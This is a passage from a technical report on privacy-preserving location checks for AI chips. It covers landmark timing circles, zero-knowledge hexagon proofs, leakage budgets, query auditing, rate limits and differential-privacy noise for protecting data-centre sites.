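Even when there are few cells, one of them can be tiny. If two landmarks in the invented country are 199 km apart and each has a 100 km limit, their circles overlap in a sliver 1 km wide and 20 km long, with an area of 13.3 km². If both answers are yes, the site is in that sliver.

This set has only two questions and four cells, and its answers reveal about 1 bit on average for a randomly placed site. But the sliver covers about 1/19,700 of the country, so the answers reveal 14.3 bits for a site inside it. Moving one landmark 2 km farther away would separate the circles and remove the sliver.

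A large cell can also reveal a site if it contains only one candidate. The three overlapping 100 km circles in the earlier example make eight cells, and the smallest covers 5,236 km². With 40 candidate sites scattered at random, a cell of that size has a 36% chance of containing exactly one.

Designers therefore have to draw every boundary on one map, measure each cell and count the plausible sites in it. A rule might require every cell to cover at least 1,000 km² and contain at least 10 plausible sites. If a cell fails, they can move or remove a boundary and test the whole map again. The site count should include places that public inventories may have missed, such as large industrial buildings with a high-capacity power supply.

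The people who set the boundaries have to test every cell, including those where nobody expects to find AI chips. If they adjusted the boundaries only around real sites, anyone comparing the adjusted map with a regular one could see which places they had tried to protect.

### Borders and grids

Legal borders are the simplest boundaries to fix, since they are public and rarely change. But a computer needs a border as a list of coordinates, and two lists for the same border may differ. If two versions of the invented country's western border are 1 km apart, a site that gets a yes under one and a no under the other must be in the 512 km² strip between them. Krishnan and colleagues leave open who should maintain the database that links shapes on a map to legal jurisdictions, and under what authority.

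A published grid offers a stronger guarantee. Suppose the invented country adopts a grid of 64 squares, each 64 km on a side, and a verifier may ask only about regions made of whole squares. Only the grid has to stay fixed, because, as with the dating apps' grids, no series of questions, adaptive or not, can narrow the site to less than one square of 4,096 km². Designers still have to count the plausible sites in each square, and in a country with an irregular border they would have to merge the small pieces along the edge with neighboring squares.

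Delay measurements produce circles, so someone has to convert them into grid squares before releasing an answer. A system that starts from coordinates can apply the grid directly.

### Proving a hexagon without giving coordinates

Ernstberger, Zhang and colleagues, in *Zero-Knowledge Location Privacy via Accurate Floating-Point SNARKs*, built such a system on H3, Uber's worldwide grid of hexagons. H3 has 16 resolutions. The coarsest covers the Earth with 122 cells, and cells at each finer resolution have about one-seventh the area. A hexagon covers roughly 1,800 km² at resolution 4 and less than 1 m² at resolution 15, the finest. Users can choose how much to disclose, for example a city or a particular park within it, according to *Proof of location without disclosing personal data* (2025), a press release from TUM, the lead author's university.

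The prover claims to know a latitude and longitude inside a given hexagon at a given resolution. The latitude and longitude are private inputs, while the resolution and the three numbers that identify the hexagon are public. The program converts the coordinates into a point on a sphere and finds the nearest of 20 triangular faces that together approximate the globe. It then projects the point onto that face, works out which hexagon contains it, and compares that hexagon with the public one. The verifier receives a short proof that the two hexagons match.

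Creating a proof took 0.26 seconds on a rented server with single-precision arithmetic and 0.32 seconds with double precision. The proof is about 200 bytes long, and checking it takes about 1.5 ms. The team also tested random points closer and closer to the hexagons' edges, where a rounding error could put a point in the wrong cell. Only the double-precision version passed every test. The extra 0.06 seconds would hardly matter to a data center that answers a few checks a day.

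The proof reveals more than a country check would because the hexagon is public. About 148 resolution 4 hexagons fit in the invented country, so a single proof reveals about 7 bits of information about the location within it. An operator that wanted to prove only that it was in the country would need to prove a different statement, such as "my hexagon is on this published list", while keeping the hexagon private.

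Proofs at two resolutions can reveal more than the finer one alone. H3 rotates its grid by about 19° between neighboring resolutions, so the edges of a large hexagon cut across some of the small ones. On a flat map, such an edge cuts off a corner with one twelfth of the small hexagon's area. About one place in 14 lies in such a corner. For a site there, proofs at resolutions 3 and 4 together would narrow the location to about 150 km², compared with 1,800 km² for resolution 4 alone. An operator should therefore choose one resolution and keep to it.

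### Why proofs add up like plain answers

A zero-knowledge proof hides the coordinates, but the verifier still learns that the statement is true. If the verifier asks for proofs about the 18 regions of the halving search, it can narrow the site's location in the invented country to 1 km², just as it could with plain answers. An operator can't prove a false statement, so the verifier can usually treat a missing proof as a "no". Zero-knowledge proofs work best with a fixed question set, which limits how precisely the verifier can locate the site by combining true statements.

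Publishing a hash of the coordinates is no substitute, because without a shared secret, anyone can hash every possible place and look for a match. Ootani (2026) measured 0.004 ms per hash in *Context-Binding Gaps in Stateful Zero-Knowledge Proximity Proofs*. At that speed, hashing all 262,144 one-kilometer squares in the invented country takes about a second.

The proof also doesn't show that the coordinates are real. Ernstberger and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest prover could enter any location, and they suggest three sources of trustworthy coordinates: reports from nearby phones in Apple's Find My network, satellite signals with digital signatures, and an online location service whose reply a third party confirms. Checking one common type of signature inside the proof would add about 4 million constraints, the equations that a proof must satisfy, to the double-precision hexagon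 program's 25,500 or so. Even with this check, an accomplice in the permitted country could receive genuine satellite signals and forward them to a smuggler.

Another weakness, Ootani points out, is that Ernstberger and colleagues' proof isn't tied to a particular object or occasion, so someone can reuse it for another object at the same place. If a region check had the same weakness, someone could use a proof from a chip still in the building for one that had left. Ootani counts k(k − 1) possible swaps among k objects in one spot, or about 100 million for 10,000 chips. Including the object's identity, a new number for each proof and the version of the rules fixes this, and it added no measurable time in Ootani's tests.

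Krishnan and colleagues' draft uses a hardware signature to tie each proof to one machine and a fresh number, but the signed record has no separate field for the boundary or its version. The draft also doesn't limit which regions a verifier may ask about. In the June 2026 version, a platform administrator or a company in the supply chain supplies the boundaries, and the verifier's owner sets the policy for using them. No rule restricts the number, size, or overlap of regions, or how often they change.

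The draft tells implementers to protect stored boundaries against tampering, but the people in charge can still change them. An optional audit log would let an operator count past checks, but it would also preserve the evidence from those checks. An operator that wanted a fixed set of questions would have to enforce it separately, for example by programming its own software to reject any boundary not on a signed, published list.

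### When the list changes

Landmarks eventually have to be replaced because servers close and networks change. Each replacement adds a circle, while the old answers remain usable. Suppose a verifier uses ten landmarks at a time and replaces two of them each year. After five years it has used 20 circles, and the maximum number of cells has grown from 92 to 382. After ten years it has used 30 circles, and the maximum is 872.

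Recalibration can add circles much faster. If the distance limits at all ten landmarks shift every quarter, each landmark will have used five limits after four recalibrations, which is enough to allow the 2,252 cells calculated above. Many of these cells are also thin. If a landmark's limit moves from 100 to 101 km and the answer changes from no to yes, the site is in a ring with an area of 631 km².

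The smallest-cell test therefore has to include every boundary the verifier has ever used. Designers need to keep a permanent public archive of old boundaries and test each proposed change against all of them before the first check that uses it.

Choosing stable landmarks reduces the number of changes. Cho and colleagues rejected small measuring devices run by volunteers, largely because volunteers may move them or switch them off without notice. Moving a landmark changes what the location check tests, even if nobody intended to revise the list.

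The paper's most efficient selection method needed 280 landmarks according to the detailed results, or about 250 according to the abstract. It starts with 100 random landmarks, so repeating the selection a week later might leave out an important one. A method that selects the same landmarks every time needed 384. Using the extra 104 landmarks is reasonable for the sake of stability if only one joint verdict is released, but releasing each landmark's answer separately would add 104 more circles.

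### Why catching cheats calls for more landmarks

A smuggler who knows the landmarks in advance could build a fast cable or radio link toward each one and make the chips seem to be inside the permitted country.

Unpredictable landmarks make this much harder. Suppose the verifier draws three landmarks at random from a pool of 50 for each check, and the smuggler has fast links toward ten of them. The chance that all three are among those ten is 120 in 19,600, or 0.6%.

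The same variety reveals more about an honest operator. Three fixed circles divide the map into at most eight cells. If the verifier instead draws landmarks at random each month, it will have used about 26 of the 50 after a year, and their circles can make up to 652 cells. After five years, it will have used about 49.

Cho and colleagues' test seems to avoid this conflict. For each landmark, they calculated how fast a message would have had to travel to reach the nearest border of the claimed country and return in the measured time. They rejected the claim if any speed exceeded 153 km per millisecond, the fastest in their calibration. An honest chip inside the country passes with any choice of landmarks, unless its connection is faster than that. The verifier can then add landmarks freely, because the combined answer is always yes and reveals nothing beyond the country.

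But a smuggler can pass this test by delaying its replies, since a slow reply is consistent with a distant country. Cho and colleagues did not try it against an operator that tampers with timing. The stricter test for AI chips, which requires the whole feasible area to be inside the country, resists such delays. It can also fail an honest chip near the border, depending on which landmarks took part, so its results can reveal something about the site.

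One compromise is to fix the pool of landmarks and draw from it at random. The smuggler can't predict the next three landmarks, and the honest operator knows that 50 circles can make at most 2,452 cells. The designers have to run the smallest-cell test on the whole pool, because every landmark in it will eventually be used.

Keeping the pool secret would add some security, but perhaps not much. The operator has to open its firewall to the landmarks, so it eventually learns their addresses. Secrecy would also prevent the operator from running the smallest-cell test itself, so it would have to trust someone else's result.

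### Measuring inside trusted hardware

Another remedy is to measure with many landmarks but release only one answer. The landmarks send their encrypted timings to a secure enclave, where software calculates the feasible area, compares it with a preset boundary, gives the verifier a yes or no, and deletes the timings. Using different landmarks could still change the answer for a site near the boundary.

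This arrangement requires trusting several parties:

| Party | What the operator has to trust it to do |
|---|---|
| Maker of the processor | Build an enclave that outsiders can't open, and certify only genuine ones |
| Author of the enclave's software | Release only the preset answer and delete the timings |
| Whoever approves new software and boundaries | Reject any version that adds questions |
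| Companies that host the landmarks | Keep no timings of their own and share none |

In Krishnan and colleagues' draft, the same role supplies both the fingerprints of approved software and the region boundaries, so one party could change both at once. Requiring both the operator and the verifier to sign every change would make it harder to add a location question unnoticed.

The verifier has to trust these parties too, since a false timing leads to a false answer. Krishnan and colleagues warn that secure hardware can put a valid signature on data from a spoofed sensor. Their draft doesn't assess an enclave that combines timings from many landmarks, and it leaves defenses against relayed messages and displaced timing servers to later work.

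Trust in the landmark hosts is the hardest kind to replace with technology, because the hosts still see when messages enter and leave their machines. If five companies each host ten of the 50 landmarks, the yes-or-no answers at one company's landmarks can separate at most 92 cells, while the answers at all 50 can separate up to 2,452. The companies also have the raw times, which can narrow the location further. The enclave therefore helps a lot if the operator is worried about the verifier's records, but much less if the operator is worried that the hosts might pool theirs.

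## Leakage budgets and rate limits

Even a well-chosen list of questions eventually has to change. The operator or the verifier can then track how much all the answers so far have revealed about a site, and block any answer that could push the total past a set limit, called a leakage budget. If the total is measured in a poorly chosen unit, the budget will allow damaging answers.

### What one answer costs

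The information in an answer depends on how likely that answer was:

bits = log₂(1 ÷ probability of the answer).

A halving question reveals 1 bit whether the answer is yes or no. A check that the verifier expects to pass 99% of the time reveals log₂(1/0.99) = 0.014 bits if the answer is yes and log₂(1/0.01) = 6.6 bits if it is no. The average, weighted by how often each answer occurs, is 0.99 × 0.014 + 0.01 × 6.6 = 0.08 bits.

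A single answer can reveal much more than that average. Suppose the check usually passes because its region covers 99% of the invented country. Of every 100 sites placed at random, about 99 pass and reveal almost nothing about their location, while the other fails and is confined to 2,621 km².

| Measure | What it limits | 99% check | Halving question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected bits | The average leak over all possible sites | 0.08 bits | 1 bit |
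| Worst-case bits | The leak from the most revealing answer | 6.6 bits | 1 bit |
| Smallest permitted feasible area | The area that must remain after any answer | 2,621 km² left | 131,072 km² left |

A budget set in expected bits can allow a series of checks that will probably narrow the site to a small area. If 74 checks each leave out a different hundredth of the country, they reveal 5.4 bits on average and fit within a budget of 6 expected bits. But there is a 74% chance that the site lies in one of the omitted patches, and in that case the answers narrow it to 2,621 km². A budget of 6 worst-case bits would have ruled out even the first check.

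When every place is equally likely, a worst-case budget and a minimum area are the same rule. For example, revealing six bits about a site somewhere in 262,144 km² narrows the search to 4,096 km². The two rules differ when the odds don't depend on area. A check might pass 99% of the time because smugglers have taken one chip in 100 abroad. A failed check then reveals 6.6 bits, but the chip could still be anywhere else in the world. A minimum area is therefore the better rule for an operator who wants to protect an address, ideally with a minimum number of plausible sites inside it.

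In *Dynamic Enforcement of Knowledge-based Security Policies*, Mardziel, Magill and colleagues (2011) find the same gap between averages and worst cases with birthdays. Suppose someone asks whether a person's birthday falls in a particular week. The asker's chance of then guessing the exact day is 2 in 365 (about 0.5%) averaged over both answers, but 1 in 7 after a yes. They also criticize a tool that counts every guess at a birthday as leaking one bit, because a wrong guess reveals far less than that and a right one far more.

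### Refusing before an answer reveals too much

Mardziel and colleagues built a program that answers questions on behalf of a user, Bob, and tracks what each asker has learned. It starts by estimating the probability the asker assigns to each possible value of the secret. If the secret is Bob's birthday and the asker is an advertiser, the program treats all 365 days as equally likely. Bob caps any advertiser's chance of guessing the date at 20%.

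For each question, the program works out what the advertiser would believe after each possible answer. It removes the days that the answer would exclude and scales up the probabilities of the rest until they total 100%. If any answer would push any day above 20%, the program refuses to answer. Otherwise it answers truthfully and saves the revised probabilities for the next question.

On day 260 of the year, the advertiser asks whether Bob's birthday falls within the coming week. A yes would leave seven possible days, each with a probability of about 14%, and a no would leave 358, each with about 0.3%, so the program can answer. Bob's birthday is day 270, so the answer is no. The next day, the advertiser asks about the week that begins on day 261. The earlier answer has already excluded six of those seven days, so a yes would mean that his birthday is certainly day 267. The program therefore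 refuses to answer, even though the true answer is no and would have been harmless.

An operator could use the same method with candidate sites in place of birthdays. Suppose 40 sites are equally likely, and the operator wants nobody to become more than 10% sure that any one of them is the real site. It can answer a question that splits the sites into two groups of 20, and then one that splits the remaining 20 into two groups of ten. After that, it has to refuse any question that would split those ten. Even at the start, it has to refuse to say whether the data center is in a region with only eight of the 40 sites, because a yes would make each of them 12.5% likely.

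The method depends on an accurate estimate of what the observer already believes. If the verifier privately thinks one site is 50% likely, a calculation that starts with 40 equally likely sites will allow answers that reveal too much. If the operator knows about that belief, the rule forbids every answer, even one that everybody could predict, because the verifier is already past the 10% threshold.

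A running account allows some questions that a fixed list could not safely include. After the advertiser's first no, the program could answer a question about the week from day 265, because a yes would leave five days at exactly 20% each. Anyone approving both questions in advance would have to allow for two yeses, which would leave only days 265 and 266. Likewise, the two circles in the invented country overlap in a sliver of 13.3 km², but once the answer for one circle is no, the site can't be in the sliver, and the verifier can safely ask about the other.

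### What a refusal gives away

Bob's program must refuse if any possible answer would be too revealing, even if the true answer would not be. If it refused only when the true answer was too revealing, a refusal on the second day would reveal that his birthday is day 267.

Considering every possible answer doesn't solve the problem if the secret still affects the decision in some other way. In an example from Mardziel and colleagues, Bob was born in 1965 and his threshold is 5%. An asker thinks each year from 1971 to 1990 is 3% likely to be Bob's birth year and each year from 1951 to 1970 is 2% likely, and wants to know whether the year is even. Either answer would double the remaining probabilities, to 6% for the later years and 4% for the earlier ones.

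Suppose the program checks only the probability of Bob's true birth year. That probability is 4%, which is under the threshold, so the program answers that the year is odd. An asker who knows when the program refuses can rule out the odd years after 1970, because the program would have refused to answer for any of them. That leaves ten odd years at 10% each, twice the permitted level.

Databases that release totals but protect individual entries have the same problem. Shmatikov's university lecture slides, *Query Auditing*, give two examples credited to the computer scientist Kobbi Nissim. In one, a database has revealed that three secret numbers add up to 15. A user then asks for the largest number, and the database refuses to answer. Answering would reveal an individual entry only if all three numbers were 5, so the refusal reveals all of them.

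The other example shows that someone can combine refusals with later answers, just as they can combine answers with one another. Each number lies between 0 and 100, and the database must not let anyone learn a number to within 1. It refuses to give the sum of the first two numbers, so both must be close to 0 or both close to 100. Then it reveals that the second and third add up to 50. The second can't be close to 100, so the first two are between 0 and 1 and the third is between 49 and 50.

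*Simulatable auditing* (Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim, 2005) addresses this problem by having the database decide whether to refuse using only the new question and the past questions and answers. An asker with the same information can predict the decision, so a refusal reveals nothing new. After giving the total of 15, the database would refuse to name the largest number whatever the numbers were, because three fives would be one of the possibilities.

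Mardziel and colleagues' rule meets this condition. The verifier could also repeat the calculation to confirm that the operator had to refuse a region check, so a smuggler could not use the leakage budget as an excuse to dodge a check that the rule allowed.

This protection works only against people who have seen the earlier answers. With the two overlapping circles, the operator answers the second question if the first answer was no and refuses if it was yes. The verifier already knows the first answer, but an outsider who sees the refusal can infer that it was yes. Logs of refusals therefore need as much protection as logs of answers.

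*Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* (Lu, Vaidya and colleagues, 2015) solves a series of optimization problems to work out what each refusal reveals, and takes that into account in later decisions. For a data center, the operator would have to do this calculation before refusing a location check, because a refusal that implies yes reveals as much as a yes, and recording the leak afterward doesn't undo it.

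### Counting what either answer would leave

ANOSY, the system by Guria and colleagues, applies the same principle to locations without estimating probabilities. It keeps a set of places where a user could still be, and in their location example that set must always contain more than 100. It works like this:

1. Before the application runs, ANOSY examines each "nearby" question that the application will use. A solver finds a large rectangle of places that would all give a yes and another of places that would all give a no. A separate program verifies both.
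2. When someone asks one of these questions, ANOSY overlaps each rectangle with the places still possible and counts how many a yes or a no would leave.
3. If either count is 100 or less, ANOSY refuses the question, whatever the true answer is.
4. Otherwise it gives the true answer and keeps the matching set of places.

Suppose the user is at (300, 200), the one point shared by the two diamonds in the earlier example. The answer to the first question, whether the user is near (200, 200), is yes. ANOSY's rectangle for that answer contains 6,837 places, about a third of the 20,201 actually possible places. A yes to the second question, about (300, 200), reduces ANOSY's count to 2,537. A yes to a third question, about (400, 200), would leave no places by ANOSY's count and only one in reality, so ANOSY refuses to answer.

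The rectangles can make ANOSY refuse too early but never too late, because the true set of possible places is always at least as large as the set it counts. Using several rectangles for each answer makes the count more accurate.

Guria and colleagues tested ANOSY on a grid of 400 × 400 places. An imaginary restaurant chain asked up to 50 questions, each about whether the user was near one of its randomly placed branches. They ran the test 20 times, each with a new random user location, and stopped each run at the first refusal. With one rectangle per answer, ANOSY answered at least three questions in every run, but only two runs reached a sixth answer and none went beyond seven. The longest run had ten answers with three rectangles and 14 with ten rectangles.

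Ten perfect halvings would reduce 160,000 places to 156, and an eleventh would break the 100-place limit. ANOSY could answer 14 questions because random questions rarely halve the map. Each "nearby" region covers at most an eighth of it, so an early "no" rules out little. The number of answers therefore measures how long the service stays useful to an honest asker, not how safe it is. Safety comes from the rule itself, which prevents even a hostile asker from getting below 100 places.

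Using more rectangles was not always better. Between the fifth and seventh questions, fewer runs were still going with seven or ten rectangles than with five. Overlapping two sets of rectangles produces many small or empty pieces, which makes the count less accurate.

ANOSY can answer only questions analyzed in advance, because analyzing one on the spot would be very slow. This suits a verifier with a published list. The questions also have to use simple linear arithmetic, which is why "nearby" is a diamond instead of a circle. A designer of region checks would probably have to replace the circle around each landmark with a polygon.

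### A ledger for the invented country

An operator in the invented country could keep a ledger of the area where the data center could still be, with a minimum of 4,096 km², which is a budget of 6 bits. Before answering a new question, the operator calculates the area that a yes and a no would each leave, and refuses to answer if either is below the minimum. The data center is in the same place as in the earlier halving search, about 300 km east and 205 km north of the southwest corner.

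| Question | Response | Feasible area | Bits spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 256 km east of the western border? | Yes | 131,072 km² | 1 |
| More than 256 km north of the southern border? | No | 65,536 km² | 2 |
| More than 256 km east, asked again | Yes | 65,536 km² | 2 |
| More than 384 km east? | No | 32,768 km² | 3 |
| More than 128 km north? | Yes | 16,384 km² | 4 |
| Inside a 32 × 64 km district in the southeast corner of the remaining area? | Refused | 16,384 km² | 4 |
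| More than 320 km east? | No | 8,192 km² | 5 |
| More than 192 km north? | Yes | 4,096 km² | 6 |
| More than 288 km east? | Refused | 4,096 km² | 6 |

Because the operator ignores the true site when deciding whether to refuse, it sometimes withholds answers that would reveal little. The true answer about the district was no, which would have revealed only 0.19 bits and left 14,336 km² of possible locations. But a yes would have left 2,048 km², so the operator has to refuse in either case.

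Once the leakage budget is spent, the verifier knows that the site is in a square 64 km on a side. The operator then has to refuse any question that would narrow the location within that square. It can keep answering questions about the rest of the country, because anyone with the ledger can already predict the answers.

A leakage budget has to start from what observers already know. Suppose a public permit names the province, which covers 16,384 km². A budget of six more bits would let location checks narrow the site to 256 km², whereas a minimum area of 4,096 km² would allow only two more bits. A minimum area is therefore harder to misapply than a number of bits.

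Even an area of 4,096 km² is too small to hide a site if the verifier has a list of candidates. With 40 sites scattered at random, the true site is the only candidate in a square of that size 54% of the time. An operator who wants at least ten candidates to remain can let the verifier halve the list at most twice.

### One account for each building

Thousands of chips can share a building, so the ledger has to cover the whole building rather than each chip. Splitting a building into separate accounts is nearly as bad as keeping one per chip. If an operator registers two halls of one data center as two sites, each with a 6-bit budget, someone who links them could collect 12 bits and reduce the feasible area to 64 km².

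The operator is the obvious party to keep the ledger because it knows which chips are together. A central ledger would need a list of the chips in each building, which would also be useful to a thief. But if the operator keeps the ledger, the verifier needs a way to check that the operator hasn't misreported which chips share a building to make the budget run out sooner.

Separate budgets for each verifier fail for the same reason as separate budgets for each chip. If three verifiers may each learn 6 bits and they ask complementary questions, they can pool 18 bits and narrow the site to 1 km². Mardziel and colleagues suggest assuming that all askers share everything and treating them as one, but acknowledge that this makes the system less useful, since one asker's questions use up what the others could have learned.

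If the verifiers share a budget and the operator answers whoever asks first, one verifier can use all 6 bits in a week. A dishonest operator might arrange for a friendly verifier to do this, then refuse everyone else. Giving each of the three verifiers 2 bits prevents this, but 2 bits may be too few for some of their purposes. If they instead agree to ask the same questions, they all get the same answers, and pooling them reveals nothing more about the site.

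Noisy answers make pooled accounts harder to keep. Suppose there are 20 candidate sites and the threshold is 10%. Everyone thinks each of the ten eastern sites is 8% likely and each of the ten western sites 2%. One verifier asks whether the site is in the east or the west, a question that gets a correct answer 80% of the time, and is told "west". In the shared account, each of the 20 sites is now 5% likely.

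Another verifier, who hasn't seen that answer, asks about a region with five eastern and five western sites. According to the shared account, either answer would leave ten sites at 10% each, so the operator answers. But this verifier still believes the eastern sites are likelier, and now considers each of the five remaining eastern sites 16% likely. Mardziel and colleagues suggest banning questions with random answers or tracking several possible beliefs. Network delays always vary randomly, so a ban would be hard to apply to region checks unless the verifiers saw only settled verdicts.

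### When the budget runs out

A legal duty to check chips continues after the leakage budget is used up. In most checks, the operator would answer the same question, whether the chip is still in the country. It can keep answering without revealing anything more about the site's location, as long as the boundary stays the same and the answers are exact.

A change in the law can require a check that the leakage limit forbids. Suppose the government bans advanced chips in one province of the invented country. If the province lies outside the 64 km square in the ledger, the verifier can already predict the answer, so the check leaks nothing. If the province's border runs through the square, the operator can't answer without breaking its limit. The operator could avoid some of these conflicts by keeping 2 bits in reserve, which would mean refusing routine new questions once the feasible area was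 down to 16,384 km².

When the reserve is also used up, the best choice may be an on-site inspection, which the committee's version of the Chip Security Act permits. Inspections are expensive, but they give the landmark hosts no new information and add nothing to the verifier's logs.

Deleting old answers restores the leakage budget only if every copy is gone, and a verifier can't prove that it kept none. An operator should therefore assume that bits already disclosed still count against the budget.

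The parties need to agree before the first check on a fallback for when an operator reaches its limit. Otherwise, an honest operator that reaches it looks the same as a smuggler who has stopped answering.

### What slower questions achieve

A rate limit restricts how often a verifier may ask something new. On its own, it only delays the search:

| New halving questions | Time to reach 4,096 km² | Time to reach 1 km² |
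|---|---|---|
| One a week | 6 weeks | 18 weeks |
| One a month | 6 months | 18 months |
| One a quarter | 18 months | 4.5 years |
| One every 20 months | 10 years | 30 years |

An operator that expects to use a building for ten years could spread a 6-bit budget over that time by allowing one halving question every 20 months. It has to refuse any further questions after the sixth, because a budget that refilled with 6 bits every year would let the verifier narrow the site's location to 1 km² in three years.

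A limit on the number of questions also ignores that some answers reveal more than others. A limit of one question a month would still allow the check with a 99% pass rate, and a single "no" would reveal 6.6 bits. The operator should therefore limit worst-case bits instead, or combine the question limit with a minimum area.

Rate limits work better for people than for data centers. In *MaxPace* (2017), Hallgren, Ochoa and Sabelfeld propose a speed limit for location queries, so that a stranger who reports several false positions has to wait as long as a real journey between them would take. They say that practical services already enforce such a limit through a central server. They also designed and tested a version that hides users' positions from the service provider.

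A delay between location checks helps protect a person because old answers become less useful as she moves. Suppose an attacker knows that she is within a circle with a 5 km radius, an area of 79 km². If she can walk at 5 km/h, an hour later she could be anywhere within 10 km of the center, an area of 314 km². The attacker would then need two more checks, each halving the area, to narrow it to 79 km² again.

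If the attacker may ask only one halving question an hour, the search eventually stops making progress. Let r be the radius after a question. During the next hour it grows to r + 5 km, and the next question divides it by √2, since it halves the area. The two effects cancel when

(r + 5) ÷ √2 = r, which gives r ≈ 12 km.

If the feasible area stays roughly circular, the attacker therefore can't be sure of narrowing it to less than about 460 km². The same hourly limit would delay an attacker looking for a data center by less than a day, because the feasible area doesn't grow between questions.

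A speed limit on the asker would not restrict a verifier with landmarks in many cities, because none of the landmarks has to move. The closest equivalent would be a limit on how fast the verifier can shift a region's boundary. In the halving search, the north-south line starts in the middle of the country and then moves 128, 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 km, or 255 km in total. If it could move only 10 km a month, these shifts would take a little over two years. But the last four would take only six weeks, so the limit would delay the verifier least when it was closest to finding the building.

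Delay still gives an operator time to notice a pattern in the questions and object before the leakage budget is nearly used up. It may also make the leak matter less, because Epoch AI's public inventory is growing so fast that many large data centers may be listed there before a slow search finds them.

### Repeats and urgent checks

A rate limit should apply only to new questions. If a verifier could repeat the country check only once every 20 months, smugglers might have that long to use a diverted chip before anyone noticed. Daily repeats would cut that to about a day.

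For this to work, both sides need a strict definition of a repeat. A check counts as a repeat only if its landmarks, distance limits and boundary coordinates all match a version already in the ledger. If the verifier has recalibrated a landmark, the check is new and should wait until the rate limit allows another.

A verifier sometimes has reason not to wait, such as when a chip that has always replied within 1 ms suddenly takes 6 ms. The verifier can start by repeating the usual questions, which should identify most delays caused by congestion. If the chip has been moved abroad, the usual country check should also start to fail.

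If the verifier suspects that someone is manipulating measurements from the usual landmarks, for example with an unusually fast link, it could ask new questions using other landmarks from a pool that both sides approved in advance. If the minimum area already allows for every landmark in the pool, using a few of them early doesn't reveal more than the operator accepted at the start. Information revealed by landmarks outside the pool would have to count against the 2-bit reserve.

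An emergency exemption without a budget would be easy to abuse. The verifier or a landmark host could cause a slow reply by congesting the network, or falsely report one, and then claim the right to ask more questions. Urgent questions should therefore count against the same total as routine ones, even though they can skip the waiting period. The verifier should also have to record what triggered each urgent question, so that the operator can challenge a suspicious series of emergencies.

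The timing of urgent checks can also reveal a site's location. Sites with poor connections or close to a border probably produce more anomalies, so an outsider who could count each site's urgent checks would have a hint about where it was. The landmarks could hide some of this by sending the same number of messages every day and using the spare ones only when needed.

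## Adding noise with differential privacy

An operator with a leakage budget protects its site by refusing questions. It could instead answer every question but make some answers wrong at random. Differential privacy is a way to calculate how much this random error, or noise, protects the site.

### What ε measures

Differential privacy comes from research on databases that publish totals about many people, where it limits how much the result can depend on any one person's entry. Applied to places, it requires that for any two places A and B, and any possible output,

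probability of the output if the site is at A ≤ e^ε × probability of the same output if the site is at B.

Here e is about 2.718, and ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the guarantee. If ε is 0, every output is equally likely wherever the site is, so the outputs reveal nothing about its location. If ε is 1, no output can be more than 2.7 times as likely from one place as from another. *Protecting Locations with Differential Privacy under Temporal Correlations* (Xiao and Xiong, 2014) proves that this guarantee holds exactly when no output can multiply an observer's probability for any place by more than e^ε. With 40 equally likely candidate sites, one output at ε = 1 can raise a site's probability from 2.5% to at most 6.8%.

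For a single location, this definition is often too strict. Andrés, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2012), in *Geo-Indistinguishability*, consider someone in Paris who wants a list of nearby restaurants without revealing her exact position. Differential privacy would require nearly the same output in Paris as in London, so the list would be useless. They propose geo-indistinguishability, which makes nearby places hard to tell apart and distant ones easy:

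probability of the output from A ≤ e^(ε × distance between A and B) × probability of the output from B.

Now ε has a unit. An ε of 0.1 per km is 0.0001 per meter, and neither figure is comparable with an ε from the first definition, as *How Tough Is Location Anonymization?* (2025) points out. With ε = 0.1 per km, one report can do the following to an observer who thought two places equally likely:

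| Distance between the places | Largest change in the odds | Highest probability for either place afterward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 1.1 times | 52.5% |
| 10 km | 2.7 times | 73% |
| 50 km | 148 times | 99.3% |
| 100 km | 22,026 times | 99.995% |

The guarantee limits only how much the report adds to what the observer already knows. Andrés and colleagues give the example of an attacker who knows that someone is at an airport but not which one. A report that reveals only the city then reveals the exact place. Similarly, a report that reveals only the province can identify a data center if it is the only large one there.

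### Shifting the site by a random distance

To achieve geo-indistinguishability, Andrés and colleagues move the reported point away from the true one, using a distribution called the planar Laplace. The chance of landing at a particular spot falls exponentially with its distance from the true location:

probability density at distance d = ε²/(2π) × e^(−εd).

A program first picks a direction at random, with all directions equally likely. It then picks a random number p between 0 and 1 and finds the distance r for which

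1 − (1 + εr) × e^(−εr) = p.

The left side is the probability that the shift is no longer than r. The average shift is 2/ε. If ε is 0.1 per km, the average is 20 km, half of all shifts are shorter than 16.8 km, and 5% are longer than 47.4 km.

Suppose a data center in the invented country is 100 km from the nearest border. The chance that the noise shifts the reported point by more than 100 km is (1 + 10) × e^(−10), or 0.05%, so the chance that the point lands across the border is at most 0.05%. For a long, straight border, the chance is only about 0.006%, because most shifts of that length don't cross it.

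But a published noisy point reveals far more than a country check would. If every place was equally likely beforehand, the site is within 47.4 km of the reported point with 95% probability. A circle of that radius covers about 7,070 km², or 2.7% of the country. If 40 candidate sites are scattered at random across the country, the circle contains on average only about one besides the true site. This kind of noise therefore makes sense only where a verifier needs to know more than whether the site is in the country, or is likely to learn more over the years.

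### Why fresh noise wears off

If the operator draws a new shift for every report, the reports scatter around the true location, and their average gets closer to it as reports accumulate. The typical (root-mean-square) error of one report is √6/ε, or 24.5 km. Averaging 100 reports divides this error by √100, reducing it to about 2.5 km. The area that contains the site with 95% probability shrinks from 7,070 km² to about 57 km².

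A searcher who knows the noise formula can do slightly better by choosing the point with the smallest total distance to all the reports. That point is the most likely site, and with 100 reports its typical error is about 2 km.

The formal guarantee weakens too. Andrés and colleagues show that n reports with independent noise satisfy geo-indistinguishability only with a parameter of nε. For 100 reports at ε = 0.1 per km, the parameter is 10 per km, so the reports can change the odds between two places 1 km apart by a factor of 22,026. *Sub-optimal Learning in Meta-Classifier Attacks* (2024) states the same rule for ordinary differential privacy, where each new release adds its ε to the total.

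GeoClue, a location service for Linux computers, had this flaw. When an app asked for a position with city-level accuracy, GeoClue added a random offset. According to the bug report *WiFi location scrambling could hide the location better*, it shifted only the latitude and used only six possible shifts. The two extremes were 6 km apart, with the true position halfway between them. If all six shifts were equally likely, an app would see both extremes after nine requests on average. Another report, *Adding random offsets to precise location doesn't reduce accuracy given repeated observations*, makes the general objection in its title. In an Internet draft on obscuring locations, Thomson warns against relying on a random offset alone if a recipient can get more than one location report about the same thing.

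### One stored point for every answer

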